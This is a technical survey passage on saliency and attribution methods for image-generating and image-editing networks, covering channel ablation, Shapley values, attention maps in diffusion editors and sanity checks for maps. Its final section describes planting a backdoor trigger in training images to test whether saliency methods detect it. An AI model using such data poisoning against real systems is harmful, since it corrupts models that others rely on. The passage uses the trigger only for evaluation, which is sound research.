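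The method gave misleading results for the VQ-VAE, which replaces each latent vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list. On dSprites, the average effect was only 0.17. Roy and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of continuous interventions, since a changed vector may still be closest to the same entry. They do not take it as evidence that the latent code is unimportant.

Latent channels in image generators are grids, so removing one affects the whole picture. In *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025) encoded 80 synthetic grey images of simple shapes with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which has four latent channels. They decoded each image with all 16 combinations of channels switched on or off and compared the results with the originals.

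The distances gave very different results for channel 3 alone. Its structural similarity (SSIM) was 0.353, hardly better than the 0.352 for an empty code. Its squared error was 0.062, the lowest of all 16 combinations and below the 0.072 for the full code. A picture with roughly the right brightness can have a low squared error even if the shapes are missing. The full code reached an SSIM of only 0.49, so these images were difficult for the autoencoder.

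Shifting a channel is a gentler test than removing it. In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a constant to every position of one latent channel and measured changes in colour and structure separately. Small shifts changed only the colour, while larger ones also altered edges and textures. This held for the autoencoders of five image generators, with 4 to 32 latent channels. Shifting any of several channels could turn an image green, so removing one would not show which channel "contains" green.

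### Removing feature channels: GAN Dissection

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) is the founding experiment on feature channels in image generators. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator resembles a VAE's decoder without an encoder.

Bau and colleagues studied generators of indoor scenes and churches, mostly in a layer with 512 feature channels. They first looked for channels that match an object by enlarging each channel's grid to the size of the image, marking the positions above a threshold, and comparing these with the output of a segmentation network that labels objects. In a dining-room generator, the area shared by one channel's marked positions and the tables was 0.34 of their combined area.

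A match does not show that a channel produces the object, so they then intervened. They set a group of channels to zero, which gives an image $x_a$, and separately to values typical of the object, which gives an image $x_i$. The average causal effect on object class $c$ is

$$\delta_c = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where $s_c$ marks the pixels that the segmentation network assigns to the class. The segmentation network thus supplies the distance, which ignores every change that does not affect the chosen object.

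Bau and colleagues could not try every set of 20 channels out of 512, because there are more than $10^{35}$ of them. Instead, they gave each channel a strength between 0 and 1, adjusted the strengths by gradient descent to maximise the effect, with a penalty on large strengths, and kept the 20 strongest channels.

In generated conference rooms, removing 20 channels erased most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which channels were removed. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suspect that the generator has learned that a conference room must have chairs. The remaining channels may also have produced the tables and chairs, since many channels can match the same object. In a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 channels matched sofas.

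Whether an object could be inserted depended on the surroundings. Switching on the same 20 door channels at one position produced a door in the style of the building there, but no door in the sky or on a tree. The change persisted in later layers, but it affected the final layer less near sky and trees than near buildings.

The method could also repair a generator. In about 10 minutes, a person picked out 20 channels that caused visible faults. Removing them lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random channels left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired images more realistic than the originals in 72.4% of comparisons, compared with 49.9% for images generated after random removals. However, Bau and colleagues calculated the distance on images in which the faulty channels were especially active,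 so the improvement for ordinary images may be smaller.

Many channels have no obvious name. People agreed on a word for 201 of the 512 channels in one layer, and the segmentation method gave a confident label to 154 of those. The method had no label for a channel that drew white bars at the top and bottom of the image. In an image-to-image model, one would also have to find which input cells activate a channel, which is unnecessary for a GAN because it has no input image.

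### Redundant parts hide each other

Suppose an output cell is the larger of two inputs, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, and both inputs are 3. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 3, so each appears unimportant, but setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) makes the same point about shuffling, where a small effect can mean either that a variable is irrelevant or that other variables carry the same information.

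*Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026) tested the weather model WeatherCraft by replacing one starting variable at a time with its average for that calendar day. Replacing surface temperature left the error of the temperature forecast over 15 days almost unchanged, at 2.055 K compared with 2.056 K for the complete input. One reason is that the model's first stage partly reconstructs the missing field from the others. A single pass through this stage brought the replaced fields 45% to 77% closer to their true values. The result shows that the model can do without the measured temperature field, but not that temperature is irrelevant to the forecast.

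Removing parts together reveals the overlap, but someone still has to divide the joint effect between them. Shapley values do this by averaging each part's contribution over all the combinations to which one could add it:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts and $v(S)$ is the score when only the parts in $S$ are present. In the example with the maximum, each input gets 1.5.

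The 16 combinations that Arias and colleagues tested are enough to calculate exact Shapley values for the latent channels. The score is the gain in SSIM over an empty code, with the full code as 100%:

| Latent channel | Loss when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 53% |
| 2 | 9% | 10% |
| 3 | 2% | 1% |
| 4 | 10% | 36% |

Removing channels 1 and 4 together causes a 93% loss, far more than the 39% we would expect from their separate losses, because each can largely replace the other. If we remove only one channel at a time, we miss this, and channel 4 looks no more important than channel 2.

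*K-STEMIT* (2026) also reports an interaction score for each pair of inputs to a model that estimates the thickness of ice layers from radar data. A negative score means the two inputs provide overlapping information. For channels 1 and 4, with the other two present, the corresponding calculation is $100 - 71 - 90 + 7 = -54$ percentage points.

Each added part doubles the number of combinations, so testing them all is impractical for large inputs unless the parts are grouped. *PBLH Estimation from Satellite Radiances via a Dual-Encoder Transformer* (2026) sorted 207 channels into 13 blocks, reducing the combinations from about $10^{62}$ to 8,192. It filled the missing blocks with values from another randomly chosen scene. The drawback of grouping is that all 168 infrared channels share one score. The alternative is to sample combinations at random, as the study of solar images did, which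 gives an approximate answer.

### Training again without a channel

One can also train a new model without the channel instead of changing the input of a finished model. Retraining avoids unnatural replacement values and shows whether the data contain enough information without the channel, but unlike ablation, it does not show what the existing model uses. If neighbouring cells were always alike in the training images, a new four-cell model without $x_1$ could copy $x_2$ into both left outputs and lose nothing, even though the existing model takes half of its left output from $x_1$.

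For each input channel, *MeltwaterBench* (2025) retrained a U-Net that maps melting on an ice sheet, once without that channel and once with only that channel. A smoothed radar channel was the most informative by both measures. But the model trained on only this channel underestimated melting on two days in the summer of 2023, and adding the other channels corrected this.

Redundancy also affects retraining. *Tracing the Unlabeled Storm* (2026) retrained a rain forecasting model, leaving out one weather variable at a time. The error score rose from 5.78 to 5.80 without humidity and to 5.81 without geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure levels. Yet using all five weather variables improved the score by 36% over rain alone.

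Retraining can also change more than the input. *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026) tested whether a network could predict each atmospheric level from that level alone, but it also made the hidden layers one eighth as wide. A drop in performance could therefore come from either the missing levels or the smaller network.

The costs of these procedures differ enormously:

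| Procedure | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Cover each of 49 segments once | 49 runs per image |
| Cover each 8 by 8 patch of a 256 by 256 image | 1,024 runs per image |
| Cover random combinations of segments (Pihlgren and Främling) | 50 to 8,000 runs per image |
| Shuffle 12 bands five times on 95 images (coastline study) | 5,700 runs |
| Exact Shapley values for 13 blocks on 1,024 image crops | About 8.4 million runs |
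| Remove each of 32 latent variables | 32 decoder runs per image |
| Remove each of 512 feature channels | 512 runs of the later layers per image |
| Retrain without each of 4 variables | 4 complete trainings |

All but the last also need one run of the unaltered model for each image.

### Editing instead of removing: ICAM

Another way to avoid unnatural gaps is to turn the image into a realistic example of another class and look at what changed. *ICAM* (Bass, da Silva and colleagues, 2020) did this for brain scans with a model that combines a VAE and a GAN. One encoder produces a content code describing the individual brain, and another produces an attribute code describing the class, such as Alzheimer's disease. An adversarial loss removes class information from the content code, and a classifier trained on the attribute code ensures that the attribute code retains it.

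To explain a scan $x$, the generator combines its content code with an attribute code from the other class. The map is the difference between the translated scan $v$ and the original:

$$M = v - x$$

A penalty on the size of $M$ discourages unnecessary changes. Sampling many attribute codes from the other class gives an average map and a map of how much the changes vary.

Bass and colleagues tested the maps on people who had scans before and after they developed Alzheimer's disease, so the true changes were known. The maps' correlation with these changes was 0.68 when the model translated scans away from Alzheimer's disease and 0.65 when it translated them towards it. An earlier translation method, VA-GAN, reached 0.65 in the one direction it supports, while Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion scored between 0.32 and 0.46.

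This test gives high scores to maps that show everything the disease changes. A classifier may need only one shrunken structure to recognise the disease, and a saliency map that correctly showed this would get a low score. ICAM's maps show how two classes of brain scan differ, but not how the generator computes its output or which input cells it uses.

The difference image also contains the model's reconstruction error, because $x$ is the original scan, not the model's reconstruction of it. In the four-cell model, subtracting the input $(4, 2, 1, 1)$ from the output $(3, 3, 1, 1)$ gives $(-1, 1, 0, 0)$ even if we change nothing in the latent code. Comparing the translated image with the reconstruction instead would remove this error.

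*ICAM-reg* (Bass, da Silva and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous quantities such as age. Researchers could then compare people of the same age for whom the model had predicted different ages, and see which parts of the brain looked older or younger.

### Changing learned features in image generators

Individual channels often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have recently looked for better units to change. One source of such units is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned set. Each feature has a direction. Removing that direction from the activations tests whether an effect depends on the feature, and adding it tests whether the feature is enough to produce the effect.

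Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) applied this to an early layer of the image generator SDXL-Turbo, using 10,240 features on a grid of 16 by 16 positions. Users can paint groups of features onto the grid, move them or erase them. Some features affected how objects interact. For example, placing a "fighting" feature between two animals made them face each other and bare their teeth. No single feature stood for a whole cat's head. A blend of many features produced one, but the strongest of them alone did not. If the cat stayed intact after one feature was erased, that would therefore be weak evidence that the feature played no part in producing it.

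Features can also differ in how much of an object they control. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), strengthening one feature changed a cat's entire face, while strengthening another changed only the upper part.

A feature that responds to red dresses may not be able to make a dress red. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *D-Scope* with 1,000 editing tasks on diffusion transformers. For each feature, they collected the image patches that activated it most, then used these patches to find the feature that best matched a description such as "red dress". They added that feature's direction inside the target region at every denoising step, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same.

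Xu and colleagues separately measured how much closer the region came to the description and how much the rest of the image changed. In one example, doubling the strength of the intervention nearly doubled the change outside the region without further improving the inside. A single feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement of a reference direction that they computed from the activations for both the original and the desired image. But they chose the best strength for each task after seeing the results, so a user who has to fix the strength in advance should expect less.

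## Can attention maps explain diffusion models that edit or restore images?

Attention maps can show which parts of a reference image a diffusion model could draw on while producing each part of the output, but not how much those parts changed the finished image. Many editing and restoration models already compute attention weights when they run, so getting the maps requires no backward passes or altered inputs. In experiments from 2026, forcing a model's attention onto the reference made it copy the whole picture. But researchers could remove the parts with the most attention and still get an image that matched the prompt.

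### One image, many steps

A diffusion editor receives the reference image at every denoising step. If $z_t$ is the latent code at step $t$, counting down to 0, and $c$ is the encoded reference, each step computes $z_{t-1} = F_t(z_t, c)$. The chain rule then gives the total effect of the reference on the finished code:

$$\frac{dz_0}{dc} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial c}$$

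The factor on the right is the influence of the reference during step $t$, and the factor before it measures how much of a change made at that step survives the later steps. Suppose each of three steps averages the current code with the reference. The reference has a weight of one half every time, but it contributes 0.125 to the final value through the first step, 0.25 through the second and 0.5 through the third.

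In real image generators, the early steps can matter most. *DifFRACT* (2026) tested a four-step version of the text-to-image model FLUX.1. Suppressing the internal features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it. Adding up attention maps over all steps weights every step equally, which hides such differences.

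*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) discusses the same issue for text models that work by denoising. It distinguishes explaining an intermediate state from finding the stage that contributed most to the final output. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes integrated gradients separately for each layer and denoising step.

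The steps also take place in the latent space of an autoencoder, which limits how precisely any attention map can locate something. Transformers process an image as a sequence of tokens, each representing one patch. In the image editor Flux Kontext, the autoencoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8, and the model packs 2 by 2 latent cells into one token (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026, *Copying As Defense*). A 512 by 512 image becomes 1,024 tokens, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder's filters overlap, so a token can also contain information from outside its own square. A claim about single pixels would also need the autoencoder's derivatives.

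### What cross-attention provides

In cross-attention, each cell of the image in progress compares its query vector with a key vector from every cell of the reference image, or every word of a prompt, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then receives the average of the reference cells' value vectors, using those weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

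Here $q_i$ is the query of generated cell $i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of reference cell $j$, and $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Like the Jacobian, the table $A$ has a row for every output cell and a column for every input cell. Its entries are already positive and normalised, so it looks like a finished input-by-output map.

However, a model produces one of these tables for every attention head at every denoising step. Each layer contains several heads, which do the same calculation in parallel with different learned weights. The image generator Qwen-Image has 1,440 heads, so 50 steps produce 72,000 tables. *What the DAAM* (2022) combined the tables from text-to-image models into one map per word by enlarging every map to the size of the image and adding them up over heads, layers and steps. It argues that each latent position corresponds to a nearby square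 of the final image because the U-Net and the VAE are convolutional. But the U-Nets in these models also contain self-attention layers, in which cells of the image exchange information over any distance.

### I2AM

Park and Jang (2025), in *I2AM*, extended this approach to models that take a reference image. A typical example is virtual try-on, where the model fills in the clothing on a photograph of a person, using a picture of a garment as the reference. Because both sides are images, one can map the parts of the generated image that the reference influenced most, or the parts of the reference that contributed most. The procedure is as follows:

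1. For every step, layer and head, compute the attention scores between all generated cells and all reference cells.
2. Resize the scores to a common size, because layers work at different resolutions.
3. For a map of the reference, average over the generated cells. For a map of the generated image, average over the reference cells.
4. Add up the results over steps, heads and layers.
5. Rescale the map to between 0 and 1, and set values below a threshold, typically 0.4, to zero.

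Leaving out one of the sums in step 4 gives separate maps for each group of steps, each head or each layer.

The map of the generated image requires an extra change. In the network, the weights of every generated cell add up to one, so averaging them over the reference would give every generated cell the same value. Park and Jang therefore normalise the scores in the opposite direction, over the generated cells. Suppose the exponentials of the scores are

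$$\begin{pmatrix}8 & 2\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

with generated cells as rows and reference cells as columns. The network normalises each row, which gives the weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), and the map of the reference is their average, (0.65, 0.35). Normalising each column instead and averaging gives (0.78, 0.22) for the two generated cells.

That second result is not a quantity the network uses. Multiplying the first row by 10 leaves the network's weights and output the same but changes the map of the generated image to (0.97, 0.03). The map of the reference does not have this problem.

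Park and Jang applied the method to object detection, inpainting and super-resolution. In the try-on models StableVITON and DCI-VTON, the maps for early layers reflected basic colours, and those for deeper layers reflected details such as logos and buttons. In the super-resolution model PASD, the early layers attended less to coarse features, probably because the low-resolution image is already part of the starting noise. The layer maps of the reference were often less useful because most layers attended to the whole reference, including the background.

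Averaging over the patches of the generated image can also hide important details. In one try-on example, the averaged map of the reference suggested that the model had not used the garment's logo. A map for a single patch showed which part of the garment the model had used for that patch.

For inpainting, Park and Jang also propose the Inpainting Mask Attention Consistency Score (IMACS), which measures how well the attribution maps in the two directions agree with the mask that marks the area to be filled in. They report that it correlates strongly with existing performance measures. This makes it useful for comparing models, but a model could concentrate its attention in the right area and still draw the wrong logo. They also used the maps to find cases where a model missed details of the reference or rendered them incorrectly, and then adjusted the model.

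I2AM works only if the reference enters through cross-attention as a grid of separate cells. This rules out ordinary VAEs, denoisers without attention, and Palette. Palette is a diffusion model for tasks such as colourising photographs, and it receives the input image as extra input channels. If an encoder condenses the reference into a single vector, every generated cell gives that vector a weight of 1, so I2AM cannot map which parts of the reference were used.

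### Are attention weights explanations?

The debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions began with text classifiers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by the word. They also found that the alternative weights did worse than the learned ones in a simpler model, which suggests that the learned weights contain information about the task. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) sums up Wiegreffe and Pinter's position as "an explanation, not the explanation" and notes that theory has not settled the debate.

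*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to explain models when saliency methods exist. It also points out that most of the debate about attention as explanation concerned simple classifiers with one attention mechanism. Image generators have many attention layers, which makes their attention weights harder to interpret.

Attention maps show the weights but not the values they multiply. If the weights from a generated cell to two reference cells are 0.9 and 0.1, and the values of those cells are 0 and 5, the result is 0.5, all from the cell with the smaller weight. The weights also add up to one even if the layer barely changes the image. They don't cover other paths, such as self-attention, through which a patch of sleeve may get its colour from a neighbouring patch, or a U-Net's skip connections, which carry information around the deeper layers.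 The Jacobian of a denoising step, which JaRS summarises, includes all of these paths.

The best evidence that attention maps can explain these models comes from changing the attention weights. *Prompt-to-Prompt* (2022) edits the content of a picture while keeping its layout by reusing the attention maps from the original prompt. This would not work if the maps had no influence on the image. However, the maps can mislead when generation fails. In one example from *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), the model left out a frog named in the prompt, yet the map for "frog" still highlighted parts of the image. After the method strengthened the attention to "frog", the model drew the frog and the map located it correctly.

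### Removing what gets the most attention

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested whether the most-attended tokens are necessary. In a middle layer of Stable Diffusion 3, the top token received about 9.5% of all attention on average. They blocked this token separately for every head and step while generating images for 553 prompts. A standard score for how well an image matches its prompt changed by −0.0005, within the margin of error. But blocking the top tokens altered the images about six times as much as blocking the same number of random tokens. The top tokens therefore affected how the images looked but not whether they matched the prompt, so the tokens' importance depends on what is being measured.

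Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found an even larger mismatch in Qwen-Image. With short prompts, 76% of the attention from image to text went to five fixed formatting tokens that follow every prompt. They then ran the model on "An apple" and "A banana" and copied the queries, keys and values of more and more heads from the banana run into the apple run. Starting with the heads that attended most to the prompt's words did not produce a banana, but starting with those that attended least did, after about 18% of the heads had been copied.

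They also switched off 288 heads during the last 80% of the denoising steps. Switching off the heads with the most attention to the prompt's words lowered the share of images with the correct objects only from 76.1% to 75.5%. The share fell to 69.6% when they switched off the heads with the most attention to the formatting tokens, and to 51.3% when they chose heads at random. Someone who ranked heads by their attention to the prompt would therefore have picked some of the least important ones.

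### Editors built on diffusion transformers

Recent image editors often have no separate cross-attention layer. They put the tokens of the instruction, the reference image and the generated image into one sequence, and each token can attend to all the others. One can still extract the part of the attention matrix that links the generated image to the reference, but it shows only direct attention between the two and misses any influence that passes through other tokens.

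Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, showed how much it can miss. In the image editor FLUX.2, they blocked either the attention from text tokens to the reference or the attention from the generated image to the reference. A language model then judged whether the edited image had lost a property of the reference that the instruction did not mention:

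| Blocked attention | Colour lost | Style lost | Person's identity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From text to reference | 86.2% | 97.3% | 45.6% |
| From generated image to reference | 13.4% | 16.4% | 76.7% |

Colour and style mostly passed from the reference into the text tokens and from there into the output. Identity depended more on the direct route from reference to output, but blocking the text route also destroyed it in almost half of the cases. Most of the colour and style information was in padding tokens, which only fill the prompt up to a standard length. When Ge and colleagues copied only these tokens from one editing run into another, the colour carried over in 85.0% of cases and the style in 82.0%, but the person's identity never did. A map of the direct attention would show little of this transfer through the text tokens.

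Abdel Magid and colleagues changed the direct attention in the early layers of Flux Kontext. The model still produced plausible edits when they set this attention to zero. But when they forced all of the generated image's attention onto the reference, the model increasingly copied the reference instead of editing it, and even a plain black reference produced a black image. They then protected photographs from editing by adding faint noise that draws the model's attention to the photograph. The noise reduced the share of successful edits from 81.4% to 24.0%, while an earlier defence that lowers the attention instead reduced it to 43.0%.

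*Mind the RefGAP* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image and video editors on tasks such as replacing one person's face with another's, and found that strengthening attention to the reference helped. In the video editor LoomVideo, less than 1% of the attention from the region to be edited went to the reference. The correction multiplies the exponentials of the reference's attention scores by $\rho^{-0.6}$, where $\rho$ is the reference's average share of attention. When the share is 1%, this factor is about 16 and raises the share to about 14%.

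The correction made the faces more similar to the reference in all seven editors, although some reproduced the pose less accurately. The original share of attention on the reference did not reliably indicate which editors needed correction. VACE already gave the reference 1.79 times as much attention as an equal split across tokens would have, but its similarity score still rose by 0.324. Wang and colleagues therefore use the share only to set the strength of the correction, not to predict failures.

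### Maps from attention outputs

For locating objects, the vectors that attention layers produce work better than the weights. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, add extra tokens for concepts such as "cat" or "sky" to a diffusion transformer. These tokens receive information from the image but send none back. The map for a concept comes from the dot product between its output vector $o_c$ and the output vector $o_x$ of each image patch, with a softmax over the concepts:

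$$\phi_c(x) = \frac{\exp(o_x\cdot o_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(o_x\cdot o_{c'})}$$

On a set of 4,276 labelled photographs, the average overlap between the predicted and true regions was 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for the same model's raw attention weights and 64.6% for the best version of DAAM. The maps were most accurate at a medium noise level. However, because the concept tokens cannot affect the image, the maps show where the model represents a cat but not what caused it to draw one there.

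*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) changes the network instead, so that a single matrix $W(x)$ summarises a whole generation run for the encoded prompt $x$. Multiplying $W(x)$ by $x$ gives an approximate copy of the image, and each prompt token's share of that product is its contribution to every pixel. This contribution includes how the model used the token at every step, which attention weights leave out. The copy is only approximate because the model still contains additive constants, of the kind that Mohan and colleagues removed from their denoisers.

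## How can one tell whether such a map is right?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out that nobody knows the correct saliency map for a trained network, so there is usually nothing to compare a map with. Chen, Zhan and colleagues built an adjoint that gives the true sensitivities of their simulated fluid, but even this does not give the true sensitivities of the network.

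One can still test a map by checking what should be true if it is right. The map should change when the network changes, and deleting the cells it ranks highest should change the output. It should be blank where the input cannot affect the output, and it should highlight a feature that the network was deliberately trained to use. Researchers devised tests of all four kinds for classifiers, and each needs changes when the output is an image.

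### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps from before and after. They also compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. If a method's maps stay the same, they cannot explain what the network has learned.

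Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which Brocki and Chung used for some of their concept maps, did not change when the weights were randomized. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the weights of several layers were randomized, although the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between image and baseline, so with a black baseline the image remains visible in the map even if the gradients are meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

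A method can also pass this test because its maps are noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that maps of pure noise get nearly perfect scores, because two unrelated noise patterns have a structural similarity close to zero. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass. The test can also penalise a faithful map. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a network with skip connections, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should stay similar too. In their occlusion tests, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain and integrated gradients, the reverse of what one would expect from the randomisation test.

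Whether a method passes a randomisation test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. The skip-connection result suggests that they may not even be necessary when the randomised network still does much the same thing as the original.

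*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects. Networks that output images present a further difficulty when they copy input values to the output. Suppose a denoiser adds a learned correction to its input, and the gradient map for its first output cell is (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0). After randomisation the map might be (0.9, 0, 0.1, −0.1). The cosine similarity is 0.96, so the method seems to fail because its map barely changed, but most of the agreement comes from the input cell that the network copies. Without that cell the similarity is 0. For networks that copy their input, one should therefore leave out the target's own position and also record how much the output image changed.

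The label-shuffling test used for classifiers has no exact counterpart for image-to-image models. One could pair each noisy photograph with the clean version of a different one, but the network would have to memorise a whole image for each input, whereas a classifier has to memorise only one label. If the network could not do this, it would best reduce its squared error by returning the average image every time, so its gradient map would be blank.

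### Deleting the top-ranked cells

A deletion test removes cells, starting with the most important, and plots the class probability as it falls. A smaller area under the curve means a better map. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and puts the most important cells back first, so a larger area is better.

The result depends heavily on what replaces the deleted cells. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They deleted image patches in steps of 5%, either by overwriting them or by blocking them inside the transformer's attention layers, which removes them from the computation.

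| Ranking | Black patches | White patches | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, random order did about as well as the best methods, and slightly better than HiResCAM. Poolpol and colleagues think this is because the black patches made the scans very unlike real ones. Blocking attention instead separated the methods clearly. Their network was right only 57% of the time, which limits how far the ranking generalises, but the effect of the replacement does not depend on the network's accuracy.

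*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with unnatural inputs. ROAR deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network and measures how far its accuracy drops. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to small photographs. When integrated gradients or guided backpropagation ranked the pixels, accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were gone. The new network may have learned to use pixels that the original one ignored, as with retraining without an input channel, so this result does not necessarily mean that the two methods ranked the pixels badly.

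For an image-to-image model, one first has to choose a target region and a distance measure. Random order is also too weak a baseline. In a denoiser, the pixels in and around the target region usually matter most, so a map that ranks pixels only by how close they are to the target would beat random order without any information about the network. Ranking pixels from nearest to farthest is a fairer baseline.

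Benchmarks for image outputs are still rare. Two arXiv searches for papers since January 2025, one on restoration, super-resolution and image-to-image regression and the other on segmentation, turned up only *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*. Neither search covered image generation. The benchmark's score $s$ is the average probability of a class within a target region. It replaces the top-ranked 20% of pixels in the region with the mean value and calculates the relative drop:

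$$\mathrm{TDD} = \frac{s(x) - s(x_{\text{deleted}})}{s(x)}$$

It then does the same with the top-ranked pixels outside the region and counts a large change there as "leakage".

Occlusion had the best deletion scores across three segmentation networks and two sets of photographs. Gradient maps were faster to compute and changed less when the image changed slightly. Combining occlusion with gradients beat gradients alone in every run. In the insertion test, however, a version of Grad-CAM scored best on both sets, apparently because the test is biased towards broad maps.

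The deletion test favours occlusion, because occlusion makes its maps by covering parts of the image and recording the drop in $s$, which is almost exactly what the test measures. The leakage score is also questionable for image-to-image models. Fischer and colleagues found that depth networks rely heavily on the scene outside the target region, so the score would penalise a correct map for such a network.

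A map with a good deletion score may still not be useful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness score with a measure of how much the maps helped in practice, and found that all three scores predicted usefulness poorly.

### Wiring a network so that some inputs cannot matter

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) tests attribution methods on cases where part of the correct answer is known. Its DiFull test arranges four photographs in a square and passes each one through the network separately, with its own final classification step. The score for the top-left photograph therefore cannot depend on the other three, and any attribution to them is wrong. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, to check whether a method wrongly attributes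 the score to it.

Gradient methods passed almost perfectly, because the derivative along a missing connection is zero. Occlusion also did well. Grad-CAM failed because averaging its gradients discards their positions. If a channel responds equally to both photographs of the class, half of its attribution goes to the photograph that cannot affect the output. The attention maps that Liu and colleagues made for VAEs use the same averaging step and can be wrong in the same way.

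Rao and colleagues tested only classifiers, but the idea extends to image-to-image models:

1. Choose an output region and an input region that should have no influence on it.
2. Cut every path between them. In a U-Net this includes the skip connections, and in a transformer it includes routes through other tokens.
3. Change the forbidden input region drastically and confirm that the output region stays exactly the same.
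4. Compute the map for the output region and measure the share of attribution in the forbidden region, which should be zero.

Step 3 matters because a path is easy to miss. For example, some layers rescale their values using the average of the whole image, which links every cell to every other.

Shallow convolutional networks need no rewiring, since a correct map must already be blank outside the target's receptive field. The four-cell autoencoder also works as a test, because its two halves do not influence each other. The correct gradient map for $y_1$ is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). A method that multiplies each latent variable's absolute map by that variable's effect on $y_1$ and adds up the results gives 0.5 for all four cells. It fails because taking absolute values prevents the contributions from the right half from cancelling.

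This test detects only attribution in the wrong place, so a map with a single bright dot on the target passes even if it misses everything else the network uses.

### Planting a trigger

One can test whether a map misses something important by training the network to depend on a known feature. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did this with a classifier by pasting a patch into about one in 3,000 training images and changing the labels of those images. Adding a smiley face to a photograph then made the network classify it as a bullfrog 95.8% of the time.

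Casper and colleagues then computed maps for 100 images containing trigger patches, using 16 saliency methods and two networks, and correlated each map with the patch's true position. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector, though plain gradients and four other methods did somewhat better than the detector on average. The test was generous, because in practice a user looking for a hidden fault would not have images containing the trigger. They also reviewed earlier tests, including some that measured whether maps help people find bugs or predict what a network will do, and concluded that saliency methods often struggle to beat trivial alternatives.

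Their scoring can give a correct map a low correlation, though. The trigger covers 64 by 64 pixels, but the network may need only the smiley's eyes, in which case a map marking just the eyes would be right. Occlusion covers whole patches at a time, which suits a compact square trigger, but Casper and colleagues warn that it may do worse with very small features, very large ones or combinations of several.

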